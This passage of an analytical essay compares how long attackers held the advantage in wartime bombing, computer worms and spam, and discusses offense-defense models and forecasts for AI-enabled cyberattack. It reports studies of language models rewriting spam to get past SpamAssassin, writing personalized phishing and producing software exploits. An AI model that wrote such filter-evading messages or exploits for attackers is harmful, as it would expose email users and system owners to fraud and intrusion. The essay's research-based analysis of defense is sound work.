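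The pressure came mostly from companies whose products the shops were counterfeiting. Researchers passed the results of their test purchases to an anti-counterfeiting organization, and brand owners used them to complain to Visa (Krebs on Security, 2012). Visa's contracts forbid merchants to sell goods that are illegal in the buyer's country, so a complaint could cost a shop its account. According to McCoy (2016), the sellers' payment processors then started trying to detect and refuse test purchases while letting real customers through. They also shared lists of suspected investigators. These efforts suggest that the complaints were hurting them.

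This does not prove that payment pressure reduced the total amount of spam, because volumes were already falling before the pressure began. SpamIt, a large program that paid spammers to advertise pharmacies, closed in September 2010, and Microsoft and its partners disabled the Rustock botnet in March 2011. Some kinds of spam, such as emails that steal passwords, also need no merchant account. Kanich and colleagues mention another kind, in which senders buy a little-traded stock, promote it by email and sell when the price rises.

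### How much spam remains

Graham predicted that spammers would stop sending if filters became good enough, but they have not stopped. Kaspersky (2026) found that 44.99 percent of the world's email in 2025 was spam. This is about half the share of the late 2000s, although the comparison is rough because different companies made the estimates. Kaspersky's figure includes fraud, phishing (messages that trick people into giving away passwords or money) and malicious software as well as advertising.

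The amount of spam that reaches people's inboxes has changed far more. Google says that Gmail blocks more than 99.9 percent of spam, phishing and malicious software. If 450 of every 1,000 incoming messages are spam, that would leave less than one spam message in the inbox for every 1,000 wanted emails. In 2015 Google also said that fewer than 0.05 percent of wanted messages, or one in 2,000, ended up in the spam folder. Google does not publish enough detail for anyone to check these figures, but they fit the experience of most people who remember email in 2003.

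The messages that still get through are more dangerous than advertisements for pills. In 2025 Kaspersky's software blocked more than 144 million malicious or unwanted email attachments, 15 percent more than the year before. It also stopped 554 million attempts to open phishing links, though not all of them came from emails. A thief who empties a bank account can get far more than the $50 or so that Storm's operators might have earned from a sale, so the attack can pay even if almost every message fails.

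### Spam written by AI

Language models make it easier to write convincing messages and many versions of them. *AI Now Creates 51% of Spam* (Shein, 2025) reports on a study by the security company Barracuda and two American universities, which found that by April 2025 AI had written at least 51 percent of the spam they examined. For emails that impersonate a colleague or supplier to obtain money, the share was about 14 percent. The researchers checked their detection methods on emails sent before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, which people had almost certainly written. The share has probably risen since, as models have become better and cheaper.

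According to Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025), the AI-written emails were more formal and had fewer grammatical mistakes. Some were reworded versions of the same message, apparently to test which wording worked best. Asaf Cidon, one of the researchers, told Shein that AI-written spam was not worrying as long as it was only text.

The study cannot show how well AI-written spam gets past filters, because it included only messages that Barracuda had already caught. In a more worrying laboratory test, researchers had a language model rewrite spam, and up to 73.7 percent of it got past SpamAssassin, a widely used free filter. The rewriting cost 0.17 cents per email. A large provider would be harder to fool, since it can also consider the sender's history and other recipients' reports.

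At 0.17 cents each, a million individually rewritten emails would cost $1,700, more than 400 times what Storm's operators could have earned from them. Sending each version to a thousand recipients would cut that cost to $1.70. Individual rewriting gets cheaper every year, but in 2025 it made more financial sense for fraud than for selling pills.

Language models may change personalized messages more than generic ones. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* describes an experiment with 7,700 participants. A program searched the web for each person's email address and wrote a message based on what it found. These messages got almost three times as many clicks as generic phishing. Generic messages did equally well whether a person or a model had written them, so the improvement came from the personal details rather than better prose.

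Before language models, a criminal had to spend time researching each victim, which limited such attacks to people worth the effort. In the experiment, personalizing messages added minimal cost. Personalized messages could also weaken the defense large providers rely on most, because a message written for one person has no identical copies in other mailboxes. Providers can still compare the links and the sending computers, which attackers have to reuse to keep their costs down.

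## How long each period lasted and what it cost

Flying bombs kept their advantage over London's defenses for about eleven weeks, while spammers kept theirs for more than ten years. For each period, the table shows how long it took defenders to develop a working defense and how long it took for that defense to cover most targets, both counted from the start of the period. Worm losses are in 2025 dollars.

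| Attack | Opening date | First working defense | Wide coverage | Length (first defense / wide coverage) | Harm | Evidence on harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bombers over Britain by day | about 1933 | September 1938 | September 1940 | 5 years / 7 years | Almost none before summer 1940 | Good |
| Bombers over Britain by night | September 1940 | about March 1941 | between May 1941 and early 1944 | 6 months / 8 months to over 3 years | Most of the 44,652 civilian deaths of 1940–41 | Good |
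| V-1 flying bombs | 13 June 1944 | 17 July 1944 | end of August 1944 | 5 weeks / 11 weeks | 6,184 civilian deaths in the whole campaign | Good |
| V-2 rockets | 8 September 1944 | none | none | never closed; attacks lasted 29 weeks | 2,754 civilian deaths | Good |
| Worms that spread unaided | July 2001 | patches, before each outbreak | about 2005, home computers only | zero / about 4 years | About $11 billion for four worms | Poor |
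| Email worms | 1999 | antivirus updates, usually within days | no clear date | days / perhaps 6 years | About $280 billion, 1999–2004 | Very poor |
| Spam | between 1994 and 2001 | 1997 (blocklists) or 2002 (learned filters) | early 2010s | up to 8 years / 11 to 18 years | About $20 billion a year in 2012 | Fair for that year; no total |

### Dates that are open to argument

The period for daytime bombers starts in 1933, when the commander of Britain's air defenses reported that observers could no longer give enough warning. A historian could instead start it in May 1917, when German airplanes began a year of raids that killed 836 people, according to the British government's *Air raid casualties in the First World War* (2015). The period would then last 23 years, but nobody was bombing Britain for more than 20 of them.

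In March 1941, crews with radar began to turn a fair share of their detections into combats. The end of the night bomber's advantage is harder to date, because most German bombers left for other fronts before the improved defense was fully tested.

The worm period is better dated from 2001 than from the Morris worm in 1988, because few other worms followed for more than a decade. The time to the first working defense is zero because patches came out before the outbreaks. The end date of 2005 is based on Microsoft's figures for automatic updating, but office networks remained exposed for at least another twelve years.

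Once someone opens an email worm, it mails itself to the addresses it finds on the computer. Big outbreaks became rare after 2004, but it is unclear how much of that was due to better filtering and how much to criminals' preference for botnets that drew little attention.

The spam dates are the least certain. The start is unclear because spam was already a nuisance in 1994 but made up only 7 percent of email in 2001. Many small domains still seemed to have no effective filter in 2008. The end date, the early 2010s, is a guess based on the movement of mailboxes to large providers, since nobody counted how many were protected.

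### Bombing deaths and the forecasts

German attacks killed 60,595 civilians in the United Kingdom. Collier's appendix, *Civilian Casualties caused in the United Kingdom by Bombing*, attributes 51,509 of these deaths to bombing by aircraft and most of the rest to V-1s and V-2s. Another official total, based on death registrations, is 62,464. This total also includes merchant seamen and people who died in army exercises and in traffic accidents caused by enemy action, according to Titmuss's appendix, *Civilian Casualties in Gt. Britain caused by enemy action during 1939–45*.

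In 1937 British planners assumed that bombing would kill 600,000 people in Britain in sixty days. It killed about 60,000 there in the whole of the Second World War.

The planners expected the bombs to come much faster than they did. In 1939 the Air Ministry thought Germany might drop 700 tons a day for the first fortnight. That would have put nearly 10,000 tons on London in two weeks, more than German aircraft dropped on the city in the entire war. But the forecast of deaths was too high because the planners overestimated how many people each ton would kill. At the official rate of 50 casualties per ton, their forecast of 600,000 deaths implies about 36,000 tons of bombs. That is almost 17 deaths per ton. *Weight of Bombs dropped on the United Kingdom during 1939–45*, another of Titmuss's appendices, estimates that about 71,000 metric tons eventually fell on the country. Britain therefore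 received about twice the forecast tonnage but suffered a tenth of the forecast deaths, or about 0.85 deaths per ton.

This twentyfold error has two parts. In *Arithmetic of Stress*, the chapter that compares the forecasts with events, Titmuss finds that a ton of high explosive dropped at night on a large British city killed four or five people and injured 10 to 15. The planners were therefore wrong by a factor of about four about what a ton would do to a city. The other factor of five comes mostly from bombs that fell on smaller places or on open country. (The tonnage is itself uncertain. Claims by the German air force for seven heavy raids were 2.7 times as high as British estimates, and if the Germans were right, each ton killed even fewer people.)

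In the London region in early 1941, a ton of bombs caused about 20 casualties in districts with more than forty people per acre, but only 2.9 in those with fewer than five. Moving people even a few miles out therefore saved lives, and so did shelters. Daytime raids caused about 50% more casualties per ton than night raids, but this difference explains little of the error in the planners' figure, because they had taken it mainly from night raids.

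Titmuss also blames uncritical use of the 1917–18 figures, an overestimate of German strength, and a lack of research. He explains in *The Expected Attack* that the government had been unwilling to pay for studies of what high explosive does to a town.

The authorities had planned for far too many wounded, and the same lack of research led them to underestimate the damage to houses and the number of people who would be made homeless. On average, a ton of high explosive in a built-up area destroyed ten houses, made 25 uninhabitable for a time and slightly damaged 80 more. By June 1941 about 2.25 million people had lost their homes, at least temporarily.

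Some of the harm came from defensive measures. Titmuss counts 6,497 more accidental deaths among children and old people in the early war years than peacetime rates would predict. Accidental deaths among the elderly began to rise in 1939, before the bombing, which suggests that the blackout contributed. About 130 children drowned in emergency water tanks set up for fighting fires.

### Bombing outside Britain

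Britain accounts for only about a tenth of the Europeans killed by bombing. *The Bombers and the Bombed* (Overy, 2013) puts the total at around 600,000. Stephenson's (2013) review of *The Bombing War* gives Overy's figures by country, which include 353,000 deaths in Germany, 53,601 in France and about 51,000 in the Soviet Union. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey (1945) had estimated about 300,000 German deaths. Italy's losses were similar to those of the Blitz, according to The Spectator Australia's *The Bombing War by Richard Overy* (2013).

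In Germany the attackers' advantage grew during the war. In 1942 the RAF lost one bomber for every two Germans it killed. The next summer, with better navigation and chaff to confuse German radar, it killed 18,474 people in Hamburg in one night. The weight of bombs dropped also rose, from 16,000 tons in 1940 to 676,000 in 1944. Germany had radar, night fighters and a large civil defense organization, but its death toll was still higher than Britain's.

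Japan suffered even faster losses. The American survey of the Pacific war, reproduced on the 6th Bomb Group's website, estimated that nine months of air attack killed about 330,000 people, including those killed by the atomic bombs. It attributed about 185,000 casualties to the raid on Tokyo of 9 March 1945. The bombers dropped roughly 1,700 tons of incendiaries that night, so each ton caused more than 100 casualties, about twice the rate British planners had feared. Yet *Perdition*, an article about a raid on Tokyo five weeks later, records 2,459 deaths from 2,120 tons. The British planners' rate was wrong for Britain, but bombing could exceed it in the worst conditions, when fire spread through crowded wooden houses.

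### What worms cost

The fullest list of worm losses is in *Rewriting History* (Johansmeyer, 2026), which collects published estimates for 24 attacks since 1998 that each cost many victims a total of at least $800 million. About 93 percent of the losses fell between 1998 and 2008, the same percentage as in Johansmeyer's earlier list of 21 attacks.

The thirteen entries for 1999 to 2004, which omit Blaster, add up to $290.8 billion. MyDoom and SoBig, both email worms, account for half. Code Red, Nimda, Slammer and Sasser together come to $10.8 billion, or 3.7 percent, though Nimda also spread partly by email. By these figures, the worms that spread too fast for anyone to stop did far less damage than the slower ones that needed people to open an attachment.

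The underlying estimates are weak. Johansmeyer found 93 estimates in 20 sources, but eight of the sources are popular articles listing the worst viruses in history, and many of these seem to repeat one another. Five of the eight estimates for MyDoom are exactly $38 billion. Johansmeyer says that almost none of the sources explain their methods, and he calls one of his own choices "loosely ring-fenced guesswork".

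The largest entries depend heavily on estimates from mi2g, a British security consultancy that critics accused of spreading fear. Those estimates determined the figures for SoBig, Klez and Swen and supported the one for MyDoom, and these four worms account for 70 percent of the 1999–2004 total. Johansmeyer says mi2g was the only source for eight attacks, but his final table shows only six with a single source, including two from 2024.

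The figures contain other errors. The category totals add up to $378 billion, but the individual entries add up to $356 billion. The original loss from Nimda is $1.5 billion in one table and $1.1 billion in another, and the loss from Melissa appears as both $1.3 billion and $2.3 billion. Converting to 2025 dollars nearly doubles the losses from 2003, although American consumer prices rose by only about three-quarters.

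People doubted such estimates at the time. *The Economic Impact of Cyber-Attacks* (Cashell, Jackson and colleagues, 2004), a report for the US Congress, called the consultants' methods "basically anecdotal". One firm had put the cost of all worms and viruses in 2003 at $13 billion, while Johansmeyer's five entries for that year total $67 billion before adjustment for inflation. *Viral Load* (Alt, 2005) quotes an antivirus specialist who asked how an outside firm could know the damage when the victims could not estimate it themselves.

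Johansmeyer replies that any exaggeration only strengthens his main point, that large cyberattacks have cost less than people feared. That is fair about the total, but it doesn't show whether losses fell after 2008, because he treated early and late attacks differently. For SoBig and Klez, he chose the higher of two groups of estimates. For the 2023 attack on the file-transfer program MOVEit, he rejected published figures of $9.9 billion to $15.8 billion and settled on $1 billion after talking to insurers.

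The share of losses in 1998–2008 falls from 93 to about 83 percent if we use the lowest published figures for the four largest early worms and the highest for MOVEit and the faulty CrowdStrike software update of 2024, which is also on the list. It falls to about two-thirds if we also use the highest estimate for NotPetya, $57 billion, which Johansmeyer excludes as an outlier. So the losses probably were concentrated in the early years, but the figure of 93 percent is much too precise. The list also leaves out attacks on single companies, including much of the ransomware that became common later, so it shows a decline in mass outbreaks rather than in computer crime as a whole.

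Counting costs at one organization gives a firmer but narrower figure. *Financial Costs*, a Stanford student project by Chou, Chong and Tan, reports the university's estimate that its staff spent $1.5 million worth of time removing Blaster. This excludes the work that other people could not do while their computers were down. The project also cites estimates for the whole United States that range from $50 million to billions. The lower figure is about 33 times Stanford's cleanup cost, and $2 billion would be more than 1,300 times. Either could be right, since nobody seems to have made similar counts at enough organizations to narrow the range.

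### What spam cost

The estimate for spam is better, because its main harm is a small amount of time that many people lose in the same way. *The Economics of Spam* (Rao and Reiley, 2012) estimates that spam cost American companies and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million a year worldwide. Society therefore lost about $100 for every dollar that spam brought in, which by the paper's estimate is about three times as wasteful as car theft.

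The estimated cost of spam combines the cost to users and the cost of technology. Users spend time deleting spam and sometimes lose wanted messages to the filter. Mail providers pay for filtering. They also pay for more than five times the server capacity they would otherwise need, according to a passage quoted in Hern's *The economics of spam* (2012). The users' share was $14 billion to $18 billion, according to dotat.at's *All the Spammers in the World May Only Make $200 Million*.

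Rao and Reiley calculated the users' cost, $14 billion a year, by multiplying the number of spam messages that got past filters by the cost of each. Digitopoly's *Is SPAM a public policy problem?* (2012) gives the number as 900,000 a day, which would make each message cost more than $40. The figure was presumably 900 million, a little under 1 percent of the 100 billion messages that Conversable Economist's *The Economics of Spam* (2012) gives as the daily total. Each message would then cost about four cents, or six seconds of a person's time at $25 an hour, which seems reasonable for noticing and deleting it.

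The revenue estimate is also plausible. At 100 billion messages a day, $200 million a year is about $5.50 per million emails. Kanich and colleagues saw about $7.90 of attempted purchases per million emails in the Storm campaign. This similarity doesn't independently support the estimate, because Rao and Reiley relied on work of that kind.

The ratio of 100 to 1 is less certain than it appears, because it is unclear whose costs the $20 billion covers. The paper's summary gives it as the cost to American companies and consumers, but the passage Hern quotes gives it as the cost to the whole world. If it covers only American costs, comparing it with worldwide revenue understates how wasteful spam is. Comparing the cost with profit instead of revenue would raise the ratio to about 600 to 1, if the 16 percent profit margin reported for spam-advertised stores was typical.

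The $20 billion a year is also what spam cost after most large providers had good filters. The cost may have been quite different in earlier years, when more spam got through but fewer people used email. Multiplying $20 billion by the eleven years from 2001 to 2012 gives $220 billion, which may therefore be a poor estimate of the total.

### Harm over time

The total harm depends on the rate of damage as well as on how long the period lasts, so a short period can do more damage than a long one. Bombers had the advantage over Britain's daytime defenses for about seven years, but they killed almost nobody in Britain for most of that time because Germany was not yet at war with it. The harm in those years came from fear and the policies it led to.

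The V-weapons also show that a longer period of attack can do less harm. V-2 attacks lasted 200 days and killed about 14 people a day. The V-1 killed more than twice as many people in total, and if its deaths were in proportion to the number of bombs, it killed about 66 people a day during its eleven weeks.

Duration matters more when losses are permanent. Suppose attacks do $10 billion of damage a year and people repair half of whatever is still broken each year. The unrepaired damage levels off at about $20 billion, however long the attacks go on. If nobody can repair the damage, it reaches $200 billion after twenty years and keeps growing.

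Most worm damage was recoverable because owners could clean an infected computer and go back to work. Cashell and colleagues thought that a short attack would have small economic effects and that recovering quickly might be almost as important as preventing attacks. People can't get back the time they spend deleting spam, but losing it doesn't make the next day's mail harder to read.

The war caused both repairable and permanent damage. Britain carried out more than ten million house repairs, and many families moved back home, though often with less furniture and more people to a room. The deaths were permanent, and recovery would be impossible after an attack that killed everyone.

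Johansmeyer points out that natural disasters caused $320 billion of damage in 2024, more than twice the losses from cyberattacks in the worst year he records. He concludes that economies could absorb more damage from cyberattacks. The comparison is reasonable for attacks that interrupt business and destroy replaceable equipment. It would not apply to an attack that killed large numbers of people, and none of the 24 entries includes a value for lives lost.

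## Why an attacker's lead shrinks, and when it does not

The harm done while attackers lead depends partly on when their lead ends, so it matters whether such leads generally tend to shrink. Garfinkel and Dafoe give one reason to expect them to shrink in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* They ask what happens when an attacker and a defender increase their spending in the same proportion.

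If a wall covers half a border, doubling its length makes it far more than twice as useful, because an invader can no longer walk around it. France's Maginot Line did not extend along the Belgian frontier, partly because of the cost, and the Germans went around it in 1940. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that the defense would have done better if France and Germany had both spent twice as much.

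### Invasions and software flaws

Their main tool is a contest success function, which gives the success *S* that an attacker can expect from the attacker's investment *A* and the defender's investment *D*:

E[S] = F(A, D)

A fixed ratio such as 3 to 1 implies that if $3 million just beats $1 million, $6 million must just beat $2 million. With a contest success function, the result can depend on how much the two sides spend as well as on the ratio between them.

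In their invasion model, an attacker can strike at any of several points along a front. The attacker needs a certain local advantage to break through, and neither side benefits from putting more than a certain number of troops at one point. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its troops evenly, while the attacker concentrates at a few points. They also assume that all points are alike, that no reinforcements arrive during the battle, and that each side's losses are proportional to the size of the force it meets.

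Their graphs use ten points, a limit of one unit of troops per point, and a rule that the attacker must outnumber the defender two to one to get through. If each side has one unit, the defender has a tenth of a unit at each point. The attacker sends everything to one point, loses 0.2 and gets 0.8 through. With two or three units each, 1.2 get through. With four, this falls back to 0.8. With five units each, the defender has half a unit at every point, and nobody gets through because the attacker can send at most one unit to each.

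The software model works in much the same way. Attackers want zero-days, flaws that the defenders have not found. If a program has *N* flaws, the expected number of zero-days is

E[S] = A × (N − D) / N

where *A* and *D* are the numbers of flaws each side finds, up to *N*. With ten flaws and equal effort, attackers have 0.9 zero-days when each side finds one flaw, 2.5 when each finds five, and none when each finds all ten. The formula assumes that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated, that nobody adds new flaws during the search, and that discoveries grow in proportion to effort until the flaws run out.

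In both models, growing investment favors attack at first and defense later. Garfinkel and Dafoe report that the pattern holds under more realistic assumptions, such as diminishing returns to searching. It appears whenever full coverage of a point stops attacks there, enough spending covers every point, attackers can find gaps when spending is lower, and the overall outcome depends on the outcomes at individual points.

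Missile defense probably fails the test of covering every point, because interceptors sometimes miss and more of them do not add up to a solid wall. If each interceptor hits with probability *P*, and a missile that gets past them hits its target with probability *Q*, the expected number of hits is

E[S] = Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A)

Suppose *P* is 0.55, *Q* is 1 and the defender always has four interceptors per missile. About 4 percent of missiles get through, which means an average of 0.45 hits from 11 missiles and 41 hits from 1,000. Both sides spend about 90 times as much in the larger attack, and the defender ends up much worse off.

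Defense against the V-2 failed at an earlier step, because no amount of spending in 1944 would have bought a weapon that could stop one in flight. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) raises a similar possibility, that even a very capable protein model might not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a weaker model.

### Flaws that defenders find but owners do not fix

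The software model treats a flaw as harmless once the defender has found it. A simplified illustration, which is not from their paper, shows how much depends on this. Suppose both sides search a program with effort *x*, and each misses any given flaw with probability e^−x. The share of flaws that attackers find and defenders miss is

(1 − e^−x) × e^−x

Now suppose that defenders issue a patch for everything they find, but a share *q* of machines never receives any patches. On an average machine, attackers can use this share of the flaws:

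(1 − e^−x) × (q + (1 − q) × e^−x)

| Effort *x* on each side | Share of flaws each side finds | Usable by attackers if every machine gets patches | Usable if 20 percent of machines never do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 0.69 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 0.23 |
| 10 | nearly 100% | almost 0 | 0.20 |

With full patching, the attacker's share peaks at 0.25 and then falls toward zero. If 20 percent of machines stay unpatched, it falls only toward 0.20, however hard the defenders search, because finding a flaw protects only the machines whose owners install the fix. In Rescorla's survey, about a third of the web servers seemed likely to stay unpatched even after a worm had appeared.

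The assumption that attackers and defenders find flaws independently probably overstates the attacker's advantage. If both sides use similar tools, they will find many of the same flaws, which defenders can patch. Bagnall (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, writes that Samba, a file-sharing program, now receives more than one report for "maybe a third" of its valid security bugs. This is one developer's impression of one project, and the people who report bugs are not the attackers, but it suggests that the overlap can be substantial.

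Assuming a fixed stock of flaws can understate how long people will keep finding them. Lohn and Jackson (2022), in *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*, model the rate of discovery as C × t^−α, where *t* is the time spent searching. If α is above 1, the search eventually runs out of flaws to find. They found values of 2 to 4 for a simple fuzzer, a tool that feeds a program large numbers of altered inputs to make it fail. For people hunting flaws for rewards, α was about 0.4. At their starting rate of six flaws a week, they would still be finding about one every two weeks after ten years.

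A program can have only a finite number of flaws, as Lohn and Jackson accept. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* argues, from experience with AI tools in 2026, that defenders can now find every flaw, but it warns that code may become too complex for people to understand as AI writes more of it.

Programmers also keep adding flaws. The model in *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (Faghani, 2026) includes these new flaws, and its backlog of known flaws grows whenever people find flaws faster than they can repair them. Garfinkel and Dafoe's long-run result therefore requires defenders to find and fix flaws faster than programmers add them.

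### How well the model fits the three cases

According to Garfinkel and Dafoe, technology can change the balance between attack and defense by creating a new kind of conflict, changing the contest success function of an existing one, or increasing investment on both sides. Their result concerns only increased investment, and they leave aerial bombing and phishing for later study.

Radar increased the protection Britain could get from a given number of fighters. Before radar, the RAF had to cover every point, like the defender in the invasion model, because an attack could come anywhere. Britain never bought enough fighters to do that. With radar, controllers could see where a raid was and send a modest force to meet it.

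Worms fit the model better if the points defenders have to cover are machines rather than flaws. Companies had already found and patched the flaws that the big worms used, so searching for more flaws would have achieved little. Firewalls that were on by default covered most home computers within about a year, and outbreaks among them largely stopped. Spam filters covered mailboxes in a similar way, but far more slowly. The attackers' lead shrank in both cases, but not simply because both sides spent more, so the three histories are weak evidence for the scaling result.

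### Four ways of closing the lead

| Method | Main example | Who had to act | What set the coverage lag | Approximate lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier warning | Radar | The British government and the RAF | Building stations, training staff and extending the defenses after France fell | 2 years |
| Protection by default | Windows firewall | Microsoft | How soon computers received the update | 1 year after the 2004 update |
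| Defense at central points | Email filtering | A few large mail providers | How soon people moved their mailboxes | 10 years after learned filters |
| Lower returns to the attacker | Blocking payments for spam-advertised goods | Card companies, banks and brand owners | Test purchases, complaints and the search for new banks | Unknown |

Three of these methods avoided the main weakness of patching, which was that every owner had to act. But a defense could still be slow when only a few people had to decide on it. Microsoft left the Windows XP firewall off by default for almost three years. Mail providers could improve their filters in a day, but they had to wait for people to switch to their services.

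Earlier warning helps only defenders who can use the extra time. It helped Fighter Command but did not help in Hawaii, where the army was not ready to act on it. Against Slammer, even perfect detection would have given people at most a few minutes.

Lowering the attacker's returns can work even when many attacks succeed. Similarly, day fighters could rarely stop a bombing raid, but they could inflict losses too heavy to sustain over a long campaign. This works only if the attacker cares about the losses. A spammer who cannot collect payments has no reason to go on, whereas a government at war may accept heavy losses. The evidence that pressure on payments reduced spam is the weakest of the four, because spam volumes were already falling.

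### Delays that technology does not shorten

An attacker's lead can last if attackers speed up while some human step in the defense takes as long as before. Faghani calculates a machine's exposure as the time its owner takes to fix a flaw minus the time attackers need to exploit it. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) gives 43 days as the median time organizations take to patch a flaw fully, up from 32 the year before. An organization that takes 43 days is exposed for 13 days if attackers need 30 days to write an exploit, and for 42 days if they need only one.

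Writing patches faster would help much less than installing them faster. Lohn and Jackson estimate that 78 percent of patches already exist when a flaw becomes public, but that half of machines still lack a typical patch about 100 days later. If owners installed patches five times as fast, only about 3 percent of machines would still lack it by then. CSET's *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*, a one-page summary of their work, considers what would happen if both exploits and patches could be written instantly. After 100 days, 30 percent more systems would be exposed than if writing them took as long as it does now. Attackers would gain more because they usually have more left to write when a flaw is announced.

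*Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) shows how an equal improvement on both sides could favor attackers. In its example, the number of attackers working on an unpatched flaw grows at a net rate of 0.15. Defenders find flaws at a rate of 0.25 and clear them at an effective rate of 0.20, and the average flaw leads to 34 exploits. The paper then doubles the rate at which flaws attract attackers and the speed at which defenders find and patch flaws. The attackers' growth rate rises to 0.55, but the discovery rate rises to only 0.50. The expected number of exploits becomes infinite, because a few flaws stay hidden long enough for attacks on them to keep multiplying.

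This result depends on a questionable choice to hold fixed the rate at which each attacker exploits a flaw and moves on. If that rate also doubles, the attackers' growth rate is only 0.30, and the same formula gives about seven exploits per flaw, far fewer than at the start. The example still shows that faster patching may help little when discovery is the slower step.

### Targets that nobody can upgrade

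Some machines will never receive another patch. In a 2026 fact sheet, the American agencies CISA and the FBI and Britain's NCSC warn about internet-facing devices at the edge of a network whose makers no longer look for flaws or issue fixes. For any flaw discovered after support ends, *q* is 1 for these devices. An owner can replace the device or put other protection in front of it. A US directive requires federal civilian agencies to manage such equipment, but the three agencies can only encourage everyone else to do the same.

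Other owners can install patches but find it hard. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* points to hospitals and public utilities, which have few resources and cannot easily interrupt their work. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) notes that there are already more flaws than attackers can exploit. If so, some organizations that are slow to patch have escaped attack only because attackers were busy with other targets. They would lose that protection if attacks took less work, even if nobody found another flaw.

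### Attackers who learn from the defense

Garfinkel and Dafoe's defender gains ground permanently by covering a point. Attackers often respond to a defense by studying it, as spammers did with filters and the Germans did with British radar. Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, builds this into a model of an AI arms race. The attacker's spending makes attacks stronger and also makes the existing defense less effective. The chance of a break-in is

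q₀h / (q₀h + (1 − q₀)(1 + δds))

Here q₀ is the chance before either side uses AI, *h* is the strength of the attacker's AI, *d* is the defender's investment, *s* is how much information the defender has about attacks, and δ is the effectiveness of the defense, which falls as the attacker adapts.

As an example, suppose q₀ is one half and *h*, *s* and the initial δ are all 1. With one unit of defensive investment, the chance of a break-in is 33 percent. If the attacker finds a way to halve the defense's effectiveness, the chance rises to 40 percent, a gain of 7 points. The same discovery adds 9 points when the defender has invested three units, but only 4 points at 20 units. Up to a point, then, a defender who spends more gives the attacker more reason to look for weaknesses. Beyond that point, the defense is strong enough that finding a weakness helps the attacker less.

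Under Bono's conditions, the race settles at a single steady state, which does not necessarily favor the defender. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's models, enough investment on both sides eventually leaves the attacker with nothing. The results differ mainly because the models make different assumptions about whether a covered point stays covered. Spam looks more like Bono's model, since spammers kept adapting and some of their messages still get through. The default firewall looks more like Garfinkel and Dafoe's, because worms that relied on unsolicited connections had no easy way past it and attackers had to switch to other methods.

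Variety helps attackers too. Lohn (2025) observes in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* that when a worm or botnet attacks a given target many times, the attempts typically all fail or all succeed because they are so alike. AI could make them differ. If an attack has a 1 percent chance of working, 100 identical copies still have a 1 percent chance, but with 100 independent attempts, the chance that at least one works is 63 percent.

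In Bono's model, defenders can offset much of the attacker's advantage by sharing what they learn. Suppose an organization divides a fixed capacity for analyzing attacks among ten systems. If an attack on one system reveals nothing about attacks on the others, the attacker's relative advantage is ten times what it would be with one system. If each system's information is half as useful to the others as to itself, the advantage is only 1.8 times the one-system level, and with full sharing the number of systems makes no difference. Large mail providers get this benefit when one user's spam report protects millions of other mailboxes. Separate companies have less reason to share, because each bears the burden of contributing while most of the benefit goes to others, so Bono expects them to share too little.

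## What the cases suggest about AI and cyberattack

On 7 April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find unknown flaws in software and write exploits, the programs that use a flaw to break in. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model produced 181 working exploits for Firefox flaws that Mozilla had already patched, whereas Anthropic's next-best model had managed two in several hundred attempts. A thousand runs on the operating system OpenBSD cost under $20,000 and found several dozen problems, including a 27-year-old flaw. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model to find a way into a program overnight and had a working exploit the next morning.

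### Three forecasts

Carlini and colleagues compare language models with fuzzers, the older automated tools for finding flaws. When fuzzers first came into wide use, people feared they would help attackers find flaws faster. They did, but today they are a standard part of defense. Carlini and colleagues expect language models to become one too "eventually", with defenders fixing most flaws before they release new code. They think attackers could benefit more in the short term if AI companies release models carelessly, and that the transition may be "tumultuous" in any case.

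Healey draws on the worm years instead. Worms could spread without deceiving anyone because nearly all computers had the same flaws. He expects similar conditions to return while defenders struggle to patch the tens of thousands of flaws that AI discovers. Software might be much safer after that, but he calls an AI defense that protects everyone speculative. He expects "a march through years of hell first".

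In *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026), published by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Dave Chismon begins with a researcher's maxim that offensive problems are technical and defensive problems are political. Chismon argues that an attacker gets a clear signal when an exploit works, so an AI system can keep trying until one does. Defenders seldom get such a signal, and they work on systems that people are using. Martin (2026) summarizes the argument in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, writing that a bad patch or firewall rule can cause the disruption it was meant to prevent, so a person has to weigh each action and answer for it.

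These forecasts conflict less than they seem to. Carlini and colleagues mainly describe the eventual outcome, Healey describes how bad the years before it will be, and Chismon describes what defenders can safely automate now. None of them says how many years the danger will last. They also have different reasons for their views. Anthropic sells the models it expects to help defenders, and Healey, who led a bank's response to several worms, admits that people with "scars" from those years worry more about attackers.

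Chismon's argument is strongest for changes to a running network. It applies less well to finding flaws, because a crash is as clear a signal to a defender as to an attacker. Defenders have also automated some actions for years. Spam filters, for example, act without human approval because a user can usually recover a misfiled email. The NCSC suggests judging automation by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. The faulty CrowdStrike update of July 2024 did badly on most of these criteria, since it crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and many needed repair by hand.

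An experiment with AI agents supports his point about live systems. In *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues ran 23 contests in which agents attacked each other's machines while defending their own. Defending agents patched flaws in 54.3 percent of cases, while attacking agents gained access in 28.3 percent. But the defenders' success rate fell to 23.9 percent when the service also had to keep running, and to 15.2 percent when they also had to prevent every intrusion. Neither of these lower rates differed significantly from the attackers' rate, so the two sides were close to parity, although the contests were few and the models date from 2025.

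### Whether AI resembles fuzzing

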